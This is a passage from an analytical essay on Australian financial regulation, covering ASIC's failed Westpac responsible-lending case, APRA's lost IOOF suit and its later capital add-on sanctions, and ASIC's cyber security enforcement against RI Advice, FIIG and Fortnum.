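| Above it, but not by enough to matter | 45,009 | None | Yes | No |
| Above it by enough to matter | 5,041 | Referral to a credit officer | Yes | Yes |

For about four in five customers, the benchmark was therefore the more cautious choice. The disagreement also made the penalty impossible to judge. Even if the whole $35 million is attributed to the benchmark, it comes to about $6,900 a loan for 5,041 breaches, but only $134 a loan for 261,987.

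Perram also lacked the facts to judge how serious the conduct was. Nobody had told him what a credit officer would have done with the 5,041 applications, or whether any of those loans was unsuitable. He did not know why Westpac had preferred the benchmark. It might have thought customers' own estimates unreliable, or wanted to avoid the work of checking them, or wanted to make as many unsuitable loans as it could. He invited the parties to explain and they declined. He accepted that courts should encourage settlements, but would not act as a "rubber stamp".

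ASIC had taken a major bank to court, as Hayne wanted, but had still nearly agreed to a settlement that would have left the law unclear. The settlement would have given ASIC a record penalty and spared Westpac a ruling on most of its loans. Other lenders would not have learned when they could use the benchmark, which Perram thought was what the parties intended.

### The trial

ASIC alleged that particular customers had received unsuitable loans, but dropped those allegations the day before the trial began in May 2019. A Westpac manager had given evidence that a credit officer would have approved all of the loans. Perram described what remained as a case about responsible lending laws "without any allegation of irresponsible lending".

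The judge dismissed the case in August 2019. He found that Westpac had taken declared expenses into account, through the 70% rule, and that the law did not require it to. The test under the Act is whether the customer can make the repayments without substantial hardship, and he did not think that a customer's current spending necessarily answers that question. "I may eat Wagyu beef everyday washed down with the finest shiraz", he wrote, but he reasoned that somebody who really wants a house can live on cheaper food.

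In the illustrative application, the customer is $800 short on her declared expenses. She can close the gap if she spends $800 a month on restaurants and holidays that she could give up, but probably not if the money pays for her mother's care. A lender cannot tell which is true from the $4,000 total, so on Perram's reasoning it can assess the loan without that total. The obvious reply is that the bank cannot tell from the benchmark either, and would have to look at her individual expenses to find out.

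ASIC's concessions made that reply harder to turn into a legal rule. ASIC accepted that a lender need not use everything it learns about a customer, and that the method of assessment was "legitimately up to the lender". Perram then asked what the lender was supposed to do with the information, and did not get a precise answer. He concluded that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" provided it does not make unsuitable loans.

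ASIC cited four earlier judgments that seemed to support its reading, but Perram gave them no weight. One case was undefended, two involved agreed penalties, and in the fourth nobody disputed the point. Justice Downes later discounted the agreed judgment against the Commonwealth Bank partly for the same reason.

### The appeal

The Full Court dismissed ASIC's appeal in June 2020. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, Middleton, Gleeson and Lee (2020) unanimously rejected ASIC's secondary argument about 154,351 loans on which customers initially paid only interest. ASIC had objected that Westpac calculated repayments as if these customers would repay the principal over the full term. For one customer that gave $6,267 a month, although the repayments would rise to $7,709 once the interest-only period ended. The judges accepted the lower figure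 as a legitimate estimate for a loan whose repayments change over time.

The judges split two to one on living expenses. Justice Gleeson, in the majority, noted that the Act did not require Westpac to collect the declared figures or prescribe how to use them. A lender can choose which inquiries to make, provided they are reasonable, and how to use the results, provided it actually assesses the loan for the particular customer. She thought Westpac had done so, because its formula used the customer's own income, repayments and other commitments, and a benchmark matched to the household. ASIC had not identified one loan out of 261,987 that Westpac should have assessed as unsuitable.

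Justice Lee agreed and added a broader objection. He asked how lenders could know which information they must use if they may ignore some of what they collect. A provision that exposes people to penalties should make clear what they must do, so a court should be reluctant to choose a reading that creates an unclear obligation when another reading is tenable. This is a difficulty for any regulator enforcing a broad duty, because the penalty Parliament attaches to make firms take the duty seriously also gives judges a reason to read it narrowly.

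Justice Middleton dissented. He thought Perram had overlooked why the Act regulates the assessment separately from the loan. The assessment is meant to prevent damage, some of which has already occurred by the time a customer has an unsuitable loan. A lender has to predict how a particular person will cope. Some people cannot or will not reduce their spending, and the bank cannot identify them without looking at what they spend.

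He also rejected the reliance on the 70% rule, which did not account for the loan repayments. The illustrative customer could have declared expenses of $5,600, exactly 70% of her income, and passed both rules, even though on her own figures she would be $2,400 short every month. She might, however, have failed one of the system's other rules. Gleeson answered that a customer who passed the 70% rule had at least 30% of her income left over, which was a positive but not conclusive sign. She dismissed ASIC's hypothetical borrowings as too general to show that the system could actually approve an unsuitable loan.

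Middleton would have required little of Westpac. It could have compared the declared figure with the benchmark and used the benchmark if that was higher. If the declared figure was higher, it could have called the customer to ask whether she could cut back. This seems the better reading of a law that requires lenders to ask about a customer's finances before assessing her loan, but ASIC made it hard to accept by bringing the case without a single customer who had suffered because Westpac did not call.

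The majority gave lenders slightly less freedom than Perram had. Gleeson said she would disagree with him if he meant that the assessment itself was not intended to promote responsible lending. The appeal judges also corrected him in a way that helps ASIC, holding that a lender breaches the Act by making a loan after a defective assessment. Perram had thought that a defective assessment still counted as an assessment.

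### ASIC gives up, and the government tries to repeal the duty

On 22 July 2020 ASIC (2020) announced that it would not ask the High Court to hear the case, citing the extra time this would take in "the current challenging economic circumstances" of the pandemic. *Regulator won't appeal 'wagyu and shiraz' case* (Kehoe, 2020) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the heads of the Reserve Bank and the Treasury had privately warned ASIC's chair that an appeal could discourage lending. Emails released by Treasury (2020) show that it sent ministers a submission on the appeal on 6 July, but departments routinely brief ministers about major cases, so this does not confirm the warnings.

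ASIC had consulted on RG 209, its guidance to lenders, in 2019, and now said it would review the updated version in light of the judgment. Revising the guidance could not reverse the judgment's effect, because Perram had held that ASIC's advice had no bearing on what the Act meant. ASIC said any change to the law was up to the government and Parliament.

Hayne's final report had recommended leaving the duty to assess unsuitability alone. But in a passage quoted by Mortgage Business, he added that if the Westpac case exposed a deficiency in the requirements to inquire into and verify a customer's finances, Parliament should fix it as soon as practicable. Strictly, the courts found no such deficiency. They left the duty to make inquiries intact and decided only that lenders could choose how to use the answers. Consumer groups still wanted a stronger law, which Consumer Action called for in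 *Responsible lending law reform needed urgently*.

Instead, the government announced in September 2020 that it would replace "lender beware" with "borrower responsibility", and in December it introduced a bill to confine the lending duties mainly to small loans and consumer leases. Pyburne, in *National Consumer Credit Protection Amendment (Supporting Economic Recovery) Bill 2020*, a briefing for members of Parliament, explained that banks' ordinary lending would then be subject only to APRA's standards. These standards give individual borrowers no legal rights and carry no civil penalty.

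APRA's guidance was stricter than the credit Act on the point ASIC had lost. APRA expected banks to use the higher of the declared expenses and a suitably scaled benchmark. Under that approach, the illustrative customer would have had an $800 shortfall. But ASIC could not sue to enforce the guidance, and a customer could not rely on it in court.

The government said the bill would help the economy recover by making credit quicker to obtain. Opponents replied that credit was not scarce, since new home lending had grown by 44% in a year, the fastest rate on record. The Law Council objected to making a permanent change in response to a temporary crisis. The Full Court's decision had also weakened the case for repeal, because banks already had wide freedom in how they assessed loans, although they still had to make inquiries and verify the answers.

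A Senate committee's majority supported the bill in March 2021, with Labor and the Greens dissenting, and the House of Representatives passed it three days later. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed on 25 July 2022 (Parliament of Australia, *National Consumer Credit Protection Amendment (Supporting Economic Recovery) Bill 2020*, 2020). The lending duty therefore remained in force, with the meaning the Full Court had given it.

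### Was the case worth losing?

ASIC spent more than three years in court, lost the $35 million it had negotiated and had to pay Westpac's costs at both stages. It ended up with a narrower duty than the one it had set out to enforce. This outcome can be read as a warning against litigating broad duties. Lenders had begun collecting better information about customers' finances after the Royal Commission's hearings in March 2018, more than a year before any judgment on the law, although the Commission could not say how effective the changes were.

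But the $35 million is a poor measure of what ASIC lost. Two courts later found that Westpac had not breached the Act, even in the 5,041 cases it had been willing to concede. If Perram had approved the deal, the public would have heard that a bank had paid a record penalty for irresponsible lending, when no court had found an unsuitable loan or decided what the law required. Lenders might have become more careful, but because they feared a rule that did not exist. The judgments instead showed publicly that the duty was weak, and Parliament could then strengthen the duty, repeal it or leave it alone.

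ASIC deserves only part of the credit for this. After losing the appeal, ASIC (2020) said it had brought the case because "judicial clarification" was important, yet in September 2018 it had been ready to settle without any. Perram insisted on knowing what the breach was. Hayne's argument for risky test cases works only if ASIC is prepared to see them through.

The answer was also less than final, because the court was divided and ASIC chose not to ask the High Court to resolve the disagreement. Better preparation might have changed the result, since the majority relied heavily on the fact that the case included no customer with an unsuitable loan. But it would not have answered Lee's objection, which was based on the wording of the Act. The government could have met that objection without new legislation, because the Act lets it prescribe by regulation further circumstances in which a loan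 is unsuitable.

The litigation did not establish whether the benchmark had hurt anyone. On Westpac's own reading in 2018, 5,041 borrowers' applications should have gone to a credit officer. When ASIC and Westpac tried to settle, they did not say what had happened to these borrowers, and by the trial ASIC no longer alleged that any of their loans was unsuitable.

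## APRA and IOOF: the prudential regulator goes to court

ASIC lost the home loans case, but it had at least been suing financial firms for years. Hayne slightly overstated APRA's reluctance to sue when he wrote in his interim report that it never went to court. According to APRA's *Enforcement Strategy Review* (2019), several unsuccessful proceedings and reversals of its decisions had made it more cautious in the years after the insurer HIH failed in 2001. From 2013 to 2018 it obtained no civil penalties, court disqualifications or injunctions. In December 2018, while Hayne was preparing his final report, APRA sued companies and executives of the fund manager IOOF, and nine months later it lost on every claim.

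### Why APRA preferred persuasion

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If depositors learn that the regulator is worried about their bank, they may withdraw enough money to make it fail when it would otherwise have survived. A public lawsuit could therefore cause the kind of failure that APRA exists to prevent. The risk is much smaller when ASIC sues over a misleading advertisement.

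APRA also relies on banks to tell it about problems early, and about half of its supervisors thought more enforcement would make it harder to get information and cooperation. Wayne Byres, then APRA's chair, told the Royal Commission that if APRA were taking "lots and lots of enforcement action", he would probably have to conclude it was a poor supervisor, because it should ideally head off problems first. Prevention is sensible for risks that have not yet caused harm, but this reasoning leaves open what APRA should do about a firm that has already broken the law.

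Hayne accepted that a prudential regulator may worry about stability, but held that deterrence still depends on public punishment. APRA's preference for working "behind closed doors" therefore made it a poor choice to protect consumers, especially in superannuation. A bank promises to repay a fixed sum, so a supervisor protects that promise by keeping the bank solvent. Most superannuation funds do not promise a particular sum. The trustee, the company that runs the fund, promises only to manage members' money in a certain way, and it can break that promise while remaining solvent.

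The Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act writes a set of promises, called covenants, into the rules of every fund. A trustee must act with care, skill and diligence, act in members' best interests, and put those interests first when they conflict with its own. These are broad conduct obligations, much like the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty. APRA administered the covenants except where they concerned disclosure to members, which was ASIC's job. If a trustee harmed a member in some other way, Hayne wrote, "the prospect of regulatory action is slight". A breach was not an offence. Members could sue for their losses, but few would do so over a small deduction from an account they cannot touch until retirement. Hayne recommended that APRA keep its power to enforce the covenants and that ASIC receive the same power. The government endorsed a larger role for ASIC.

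### The case against IOOF

APRA had been trying to resolve its concerns about conflicts of interest at IOOF since 2015, according to the news report *Australian regulator loses court battle against wealth manager IOOF*. APRA (2019) said it turned to directions, licence conditions and a lawsuit after concluding that the company was making too little progress. It sued two IOOF trustee companies, managing director Christopher Kelaher and chairman George Venardos. It also asked the court to disqualify both men and three other officers.

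APRA's main allegation was that IOOF had used members' own money to compensate them for losses the company had caused. Suppose a trustee's mistake costs members $1 million, and the trustee restores their accounts from a reserve that already belongs to the fund. The account balances are correct again, but the members as a group are still $1 million worse off, and the company responsible has paid nothing. APRA argued that the trustees should have considered whether the fund had a claim against IOOF companies, including the trustees themselves, who had an obvious interest in not finding one.

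APRA relied on five incidents. In one, which began with an overpayment, it challenged the original error, the plan to fix it and the plan to compensate members. The hearing took nine days in July 2019, and on 20 September Justice Jagot dismissed the whole case and ordered APRA to pay costs. A month later she was one of the three appeal judges who found against Westpac over its superannuation calls, so she was willing to find against a large financial firm.

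Nobody disputed APRA's account of the basic facts, and the judge did not reject it. Her reasons, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority v Kelaher [2019] FCA 1521* (2019), mainly concern how APRA framed and proved its case. APRA called no witnesses and relied entirely on IOOF's own documents, including, according to CommBar Matters' *APRA does not appeal IOOF judgment; may seek regulatory or legislative changes*, the company's reports to APRA about its own conduct. The judge gave these documents little weight as evidence of a breach because people whose qualifications were mostly unknown had written them after the event for particular purposes, often in general terms. An employee's statement after an error that the controls were inadequate does not establish what the controls were or whether a careful trustee would have had better ones.

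To show that a trustee had been careless, APRA needed to prove what system the trustee had used and what was wrong with it. APRA also needed to address whether the trustee could have foreseen the flaw, whether a reasonable alternative was available, and how serious the consequences might be. Justice Jagot thought APRA had instead treated the incidents themselves as proof of carelessness. She also held that a company's admission of a legal conclusion has no effect, because the court has to reach that conclusion on all the evidence. Justice Downes took a similar view of the Commonwealth Bank's breach report three years later.

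Jagot found fault with APRA's legal arguments too. By treating every loss as evidence of a breach, APRA had in effect made the trustees insurers of their members, which is contrary to principle. When a trustee decides whether a member is entitled to a payment, for example after an injury, it must properly consider the relevant information and obtain more if necessary. APRA also wanted similarly strict requirements to apply to the day-to-day decisions of a large fund, but did not explain why they should.

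Hilder and Standen (2019) seem right to describe the result, in the title of their paper, as *Not proven, but not necessarily an endorsement either*. The judge could not have found that IOOF's systems were good, because nobody had proved what those systems were. APRA did not appeal, so the courts never decided whether IOOF would have escaped liability if APRA had presented better evidence.

The lawsuit produced an answer in nine months, after about three years of private discussions had failed, so the defeat does not show that APRA would have done better to keep negotiating. But APRA had gathered little of the evidence that a judge would want, a predictable weakness in an agency that seldom expects to go to court. In March 2019, when the IOOF suit was already under way, APRA's own enforcement review warned that supervisors needed to be more forceful with uncooperative firms, partly to leave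 a strong trail of evidence.

### "Constructively tough"

APRA's deputy chair, John Lonsdale, led that review. His advisory panel included Sarah Court, then at the competition regulator, who later became ASIC's deputy chair and helped ASIC move away from the "why not litigate?" approach. Lonsdale's team concluded that APRA had treated enforcement as a last resort and had in practice reserved it for imminent threats to a firm's survival. One staff member described a view that APRA should use coercive powers only if the firm would accept them or APRA was "guaranteed of victory" in court.

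APRA had been especially hesitant about what the reviewers called behavioural risks, such as poor governance or a culture in which staff ignore warnings. The standards for these are qualitative, so APRA had to judge whether a firm had breached them and how quickly it should improve. Instead, APRA often tolerated long delays, and some problems remained unresolved while staff changed at both APRA and the firm. ASIC had much the same difficulty with fairness, except that APRA mostly dealt with the difficulty in private.

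The review also challenged the belief that enforcement makes firms less candid. Other regulators told Lonsdale's team that fair enforcement, or a credible threat of it, improved cooperation, and that sophisticated firms could keep a dispute separate from routine supervision. Those regulators may overrate the effects of their own enforcement, but the APRA supervisors who feared the opposite were also giving opinions, and most had little experience of enforcement.

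In April 2019 APRA adopted a "constructively tough" enforcement policy. APRA promised to act earlier, take enforcement action over behavioural as well as financial risks, and set public examples to deter other firms. It would still consider whether publicity could endanger financial stability. The policy did not make court the starting point. APRA counted directions and licence conditions as enforcement, and the reviewers expected most of its work to remain informal. Soljo, Bonner-Evans and Trevanion, lawyers at Allens, noted that the policy did not go as far as "why not litigate?".

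### What APRA has used since

Since then APRA has become much more willing to act in public, but mostly without going to court. Its preferred sanction against large banks has been to make them hold extra capital, sometimes along with an undertaking or licence conditions.

| Firm | Measures | APRA's concern |
|---|---|---|
| ANZ | $500 million of extra capital in 2019, raised to $750 million in 2024 and $1 billion in April 2025; undertaking in April 2025 | Weak management of non-financial risk and poor risk culture |
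| Bendigo and Adelaide Bank | $50 million of extra capital from January 2026; licence conditions in August 2026; agreed $8 million court penalty in November 2026 | Weak risk management; controls exposed by a 2023 cyber attack |
| ING Australia | $50 million of extra capital and licence conditions in September 2026 | Years of overstated liquidity |
| Macquarie | $100 million of extra capital in November 2026, on top of an existing $500 million | Understated capital in its non-bank business since 2019 |

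The trade press reported the ING and Macquarie measures in *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures* (Martin, 2026) and *Macquarie faces $100m overlay after capital miscalculation breach* (Martin, 2026). Both matters concerned figures that APRA could check, whereas the ANZ matter depended on a broader judgment about how people in the bank behaved.

ANZ's undertaking followed problems in its Global Markets business. APRA (2025) required the bank to have an independent reviewer find the root causes of its weaknesses, then to write a plan to fix them and have an independent reviewer check the work. Senior people must attest to APRA when the work is complete, and their pay depends partly on delivering it. The terms resemble those ASIC negotiated with ANZ over fees for no service in 2018, but are much more intrusive. APRA approved the plan in November 2025, according to ANZ's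 *Our commitment to uplifting non-financial risk*. The bank says it has "acknowledged APRA's concerns", which is similar to how it described its position in 2018.

The exception is the case APRA brought against Bendigo and Adelaide Bank in August 2026, the first civil penalty case under the accountability regime for banks and their executives (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank*, 2026). The regime sets another broad standard, requiring a bank to act with honesty and integrity, and with due skill, care and diligence. Bendigo had permitted very weak passwords in a network of smaller brands that operated under its licence, according to APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026). A hacker entered about 257 accounts and made unauthorised transactions worth around $490,000. The bank reimbursed all 87 customers who lost money.

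APRA also alleged a simpler breach. In its *Originating application* (2026), APRA asked the court to declare that for a year no executive's formal statement of responsibilities had covered the network's information technology. A judge can establish that by reading the statements, without deciding how much care is enough. Bendigo admitted both breaches and agreed to the $8 million before APRA filed the case. Justice O'Bryan approved the penalty in November, according to Martin's *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach* (2026). APRA therefore won its first penalty under the regime without proving a disputed standard, so it remains unclear how it would fare against a bank that contested the case, as IOOF did.

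### Can extra capital deter?

Capital here means the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. When APRA raises a bank's requirement by $50 million, the bank does not pay APRA $50 million. It has to fund that much more of its business with shareholders' money, which usually costs more than borrowing. A rough estimate of the annual cost is:

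annual cost = *K*(*e* − *d*)

Here *K* is the extra capital, *e* is the return shareholders expect and *d* is the cost of the borrowing it replaces. If *e* is 10% and *d* is 5% (invented but plausible figures), ANZ's $1 billion of extra capital would cost it $50 million a year. Bendigo's $50 million would cost $2.5 million a year, and the total would reach the $8 million penalty after a little over three years.

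The real cost may be lower, because banks usually hold more capital than they must. The extra requirement then reduces the surplus without forcing the bank to raise money. Bendigo's main capital ratio stayed above its board's targets, according to The Motley Fool's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank hit with APRA capital charge, faces AUSTRAC probe* (2025). ANZ (2025) put the effect of its last $250 million at 0.05 percentage points of its main capital ratio.

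For a prudential regulator, this sanction has two advantages over a penalty. The money stays in the bank, where it can absorb losses. The cost also continues until the bank fixes the problem to APRA's satisfaction, so the bank can save money by finishing early, an incentive it would not have after paying a penalty.

The same feature makes extra capital a weaker deterrent. A bank that breaks a rule, gets caught and fixes the problem within six months pays very little for the original breach, and its shareholders still own the capital. A bank deciding how much to spend on compliance could reasonably wait to see whether APRA notices. Extra capital also has a mixed record of getting banks to fix their problems. ANZ had been subject to the $500 million requirement since 2019, yet in 2025 Lonsdale, by then APRA's chair, called its problems "persistent and prevalent". ANZ might have done even less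 without the requirement, but five years of it had little visible effect.

APRA also could not have used this sanction to enforce the superannuation covenants. It lists capital adjustments as a tool for banks and insurers, not superannuation trustees. The sanction it has come to rely on therefore does not address the gap that worried Hayne most and led to the IOOF case.

### What is lost without a ruling

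Other banks can learn what APRA dislikes from its reasons for acting against ANZ and from the consultant's report that ANZ published on its own failings. They can't learn what the law requires, because no court has decided how poor a bank's risk culture must be before it breaches a legal duty, or whether ANZ's was that poor. APRA may well be right about ANZ, but it was also confident about IOOF, and its case there failed when a judge examined the evidence.

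APRA should not leave a dangerous weakness in a bank while it waits years for a judgment, but it can act on the weakness and also sue. It imposed extra capital and licence conditions on Bendigo and took it to court, which weakens the argument that suing a bank is too dangerous. The case was a mild test of that argument, because the bank had already admitted the breaches and the attack was more than three years old. A contested suit over a current weakness at a major bank would be riskier, and APRA could reasonably fix the weakness first and sue later.

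## RI Advice and FIIG: the broad duty applied to cyber security

Bendigo's weak passwords were a matter for APRA, but ASIC had been suing firms over poor cyber security since 2020. LSJ's *Application of s 912A(1) Corporations Act and cybersecurity obligations* notes that Australian legislation sets no prescriptive cyber security standards, so the risk falls under the general duties of licensed firms in section 912A(1) of the Corporations Act. ASIC relied on the duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and on paragraphs (d) and (h), which require adequate resources and adequate risk management systems. Neither paragraph mentions cyber security, and deciding what is "adequate" takes as much judgment as deciding what is fair.

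### RI Advice: a breach without a penalty

RI Advice licensed independent advice practices, which advised clients on its behalf. It belonged to ANZ until the end of September 2018 and then to IOOF, the group that APRA sued just over two months later. After May 2018 the practices served at least 60,000 clients, and they kept copies of documents such as passports and driver's licences.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022) describes nine incidents at these practices between 2014 and 2020. In June 2014 a hacker used an adviser's email account to ask clients for money, and one client transferred about $50,000. At another practice, everyone used the same password. In the most serious incident, an intruder had access to a practice's server for several months from December 2017 and compromised the personal information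 of several thousand clients.

ASIC sued RI Advice in August 2020 and asked for a penalty. Its statement of claim grew to more than 250 pages, and both sides hired experts to explain what security an organisation like RI Advice should have had. The parties settled just before the trial was due to start in April 2022. RI Advice admitted that its controls were inadequate in May 2018 and that it then took too long, until August 2021, to get better ones working across its network. Justice Rofe declared that it had breached the broad duty and paragraph (h). She ordered it to hire a cyber security expert, adopt any further measures the expert thought necessary, and pay $750,000 towards ASIC's costs.

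The agreed orders included no penalty, although one had been available for about three quarters of the period. The judgment does not explain why ASIC gave it up. RI Advice had already improved its systems considerably, which may have been part of the reason. ASIC (2022) used the result to encourage all firms to follow the advice of the government's Australian Cyber Security Centre.

The two sides still disagreed about the legal test, so Justice Rofe had to decide it. ASIC had cited an earlier case for the idea that a firm is inefficient if it falls short of the performance "that the public is entitled to expect". RI Advice objected that public expectations were the wrong measure, and the judge agreed. She reasoned that ordinary people can judge a firm that charges fees for no service, but cyber risk management is highly technical. The standard is therefore what a reasonable person qualified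 in the field would consider adequate. The court decides whether a firm has met that standard, probably with the help of expert evidence. Justice Rofe added that a firm can reduce cyber risk to an acceptable level but cannot eliminate it.

Under this approach, inadequate security may be easier to prove than unfairness. Nobody is a qualified expert on fairness, but a security specialist can testify about how quickly a careful firm installs software updates. Later that year, ASIC lost its case over the Commonwealth Bank's account fees, partly because it brought no expert evidence about what the bank should have done. But experts are expensive and often disagree. Because RI Advice settled, Justice Rofe never had to choose between the two sides' experts.

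### What FIIG lacked

FIIG Securities deals in bonds and other fixed income investments. Between 2019 and 2023 it controlled roughly $3 billion to $3.7 billion of its clients' assets. In an attack that began on 19 May 2023, hackers downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data from its servers, including clients' personal information. Screenshots of two documents later appeared on the dark web.

ASIC sued FIIG on 12 March 2025, according to the law firm Corrs' *Cybersecurity enforcement intensifies*, and FIIG admitted the breaches. On 9 February 2026 Justice Derrington ordered FIIG to pay a $2.5 million penalty and $500,000 towards ASIC's costs, and to complete a compliance programme under an independent expert. This was the first civil penalty a court had imposed on a licensed firm for breaching its general duties through poor cyber security, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *First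 ASIC Penalty For Cybersecurity Failures*. The declarations cover the period from 13 March 2019, the first day on which a breach of section 912A(1)(a) could attract a penalty.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026) sets out what was missing in more than 20 paragraphs. The main failings were these:

| Area | What FIIG lacked or did wrong |
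|---|---|
| Response to an attack | Until about January 2023, no plan that covered detection, containment and recovery, named the staff to contact and required yearly tests |
| Privileged accounts | Until at least February 2023, staff also used some of these powerful accounts for ordinary work; the passwords could be shorter than 14 characters and were in files on the network |
| Access rights | No quarterly review of who could use what |
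| Search for weaknesses | No vulnerability scans; one round of penetration testing (a simulated attack), in about February 2023, and a test of the website in about 2021 |
| Firewalls | Internal computers could connect directly to outside file-transfer servers |
| Detection software | Installed on only some machines and more than two versions out of date; nobody checked its alerts daily |
| Software updates | No plan for finding them; known flaws called EternalBlue and BlueKeep left open for years |
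| Remote access | From late 2022, no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) |
| Training | No mandatory course; new staff learned that the policies existed, and all staff received two emails about phishing or spam in 2022 |
| Review | No regular check of whether the controls worked |

FIIG had not fixed the BlueKeep flaw by 29 May 2023, ten days after the attack began. It had bought some of the right equipment, including modern firewalls, but had not set up the firewalls to restrict outgoing traffic properly. Its 9 to 14 IT staff did not have enough security expertise or time to do the work. Much of the problem was therefore in how FIIG ran its systems, and a regulator that only checked whether the firm owned a firewall would miss it.

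### How the court judged "adequate"

A successful attack does not prove that a firm broke the law. Justice Derrington noted that hostile countries support hackers and that it would be "all but impossible to prevent every cyber attack". In 2022 he had similarly held that the broad duty did not require NAB to achieve absolute perfection in charging fees. A firm can also breach the duty without suffering an attack. FIIG's breaches began more than four years before hackers downloaded its data.

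ASIC and FIIG agreed on five matters that should inform the standard:

- the nature of the business, including its size and resources
- the personal information it held
- the value of the assets it held and the funds it advised on
- the size of the cyber risks and their possible consequences
- what it had promised its clients by contract.

FIIG had told clients in its custody terms that its computer systems were secure. The list also means that the same measures will not suit every firm. An advice business with two staff and 100 clients could argue that it needs a much simpler system than a firm that looks after $3 billion.

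These factors explain why FIIG needed strong security, but not why a password should have 14 characters or why a firm should install critical updates within 30 days. Those figures came from ASIC and FIIG's agreed statement of facts. Justice Derrington wrote that the appropriate level of security appeared "inferentially" from the list of failings, meaning that a reader can work out what FIIG should have had from what it admitted it lacked. The judge did not discuss any expert evidence that might have explained the figures.

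The agreed legal principles again referred to the performance "the public is entitled to expect". This is compatible with Justice Rofe's judgment. She accepted that the public is entitled to a reasonable standard and denied only that public opinion determines what that standard requires. But she had expected qualified people to inform the court's decision, and the FIIG judgment does not show how such people would have informed it.

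An expert has a clearer role after the judgment. FIIG has 90 days to hire one whom ASIC approves, and it must pay for the whole process. The expert reports on what further controls, staff or other resources FIIG needs, and FIIG agrees a timetable with ASIC for providing them. The expert later reports on whether FIIG has done so. FIIG's chief executive must then attest that he or she has read both reports and believes the work is complete.

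ASIC had negotiated similar checks in ANZ's 2018 undertaking over fees for no service, but without a penalty. In FIIG's case, ASIC obtained them with a penalty and a public finding of breach. The programme was also under a court order from the start, and the order carries a warning that anyone who disobeys it may face imprisonment or the seizure of property.

### Three breaches from one set of failings

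Justice Derrington declared that FIIG had breached three duties. All three breaches arose at least partly from weak security, but ASIC would have had to prove different things for each if FIIG had denied them.

| Duty | What FIIG admitted | What ASIC would have to prove in a contested case |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate resources, paragraph (d) | Too little technology, expertise and money for security | What resources a business like this needed, and that it did not have them |
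| Adequate risk management, paragraph (h) | Failure to carry out the controls in its own risk management system | What the firm's documents required, what it did, and that the gap made the system inadequate |
| "Efficiently, honestly and fairly", paragraph (a) | Failure to do all things necessary, because of its weak security, resources and risk management | That the firm neglected steps needed to reach a reasonable standard of service |

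FIIG also accepted that weak security measures were themselves a failure of risk management. But the parties kept this out of the declaration on paragraph (h), which covers only FIIG's failure to carry out controls it had already adopted.

The broad duty added fairly little to the case against FIIG. The declaration under paragraph (a) repeats the other failures and adds that FIIG therefore did not do everything necessary. ASIC could probably have described the same conduct under paragraphs (d) and (h) alone. In practice, the third breach mainly raised the maximum penalty, which was $13.75 million per contravention, to $41.25 million. Even two contraventions would have exposed FIIG to a penalty of more than twice its net assets. The judge treated the overlapping breaches as a single course of conduct to avoid punishing FIIG more than once for the same failing.

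### A firm's own policies as evidence

FIIG's written policies counted against it because it admitted that it had not fully carried out some of the procedures set out in two information security policies and in the yearly audits of its custody business. Justice Derrington called this conduct "factually distinct" from having weak controls, though he did not list the procedures.

Such evidence spares a regulator some of the hardest work in a case about a broad standard. Suppose a firm's policy requires a monthly network scan, but its records show none for two years. ASIC can prove from those documents that the firm didn't follow its policy, without calling an expert on how often careful firms scan.

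Judges had given little weight to documents in which the Commonwealth Bank and IOOF conceded, after something had gone wrong, that their controls were not good enough. A security policy is more useful as evidence because it describes particular steps and the firm wrote it before anything went wrong.

But a gap between policy and practice is not always a breach. A firm might stop running a monthly scan because new software checks the network continuously, but forget to update the policy. FIIG admitted that its failures made its risk management inadequate, so Justice Derrington did not have to decide how far a firm may depart from its own policy before it breaks the law.

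Firms could respond by adopting policies that require almost nothing and so are easy to follow. ASIC's case against Fortnum Private Wealth, another licensed firm with a network of advice practices, shows how a regulator can deal with that. In its *Originating Process* (2025), ASIC alleged both that Fortnum's policy was too weak and that Fortnum did not enforce it.

Under the policy, issued in April 2021, practices had to complete a questionnaire about their security and sign a form confirming the measures they had taken. By the deadline of 1 September 2021, about 44% had completed the questionnaire and about 11% had signed the form. Fortnum had between 81 and 94 practices in these years, so about nine or ten had signed. A practice could also answer "no" to the security questions without having to change anything.

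According to ASIC, Fortnum decided in mid-2022 that its minimum requirements were not strict enough. It stopped requiring practices to complete the old forms and began writing a new policy, but did not issue it until May 2023. In September 2022, hackers took more than 200 gigabytes of data on up to 9,828 clients from one practice. Fortnum's decision to revise the policy became part of the case against it. ASIC's complaint was that Fortnum had identified the weakness and then left its practices without interim measures for about a year, although relying on that decision could discourage firms from reviewing their policies honestly.

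### The penalty and the cost of compliance

Justice Derrington put the cost of the security FIIG should have had at about $1.2 million over the period, or roughly $280,000 a year. The $2.5 million penalty was just over twice that total. It was also about 20% of FIIG's net assets and 8% of its annual turnover, which he thought made it far more than a cost of doing business. techpartner.news' *Investment firm FIIG ordered to pay $2.5m over cyber security breach* quotes ASIC as saying that the consequences "far exceeded" the cost of adequate controls.

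Whether this would deter another firm depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to be attacked and sued. Let *a* be the chance of a damaging attack over the period, and *s* the chance that ASIC then sues successfully. FIIG spent about $1.5 million on repairing the damage, and the penalty and ASIC's costs came to another $3 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of weak security is therefore:

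*a*(1.5 + 3*s*)

If the firm is certain that ASIC will sue after an attack (*s* = 1), spending $1.2 million on controls pays for itself once the chance of an attack exceeds 27%. If the firm expects ASIC to sue after only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to 67%. The calculation leaves out lost customers, the firm's own lawyers and the compliance programme, all of which make weak security more expensive. But it assumes that good controls would have prevented the whole loss, whereas the parties agreed only that such controls would have increased FIIG's chance of detecting the attack and protecting some or all of the data.

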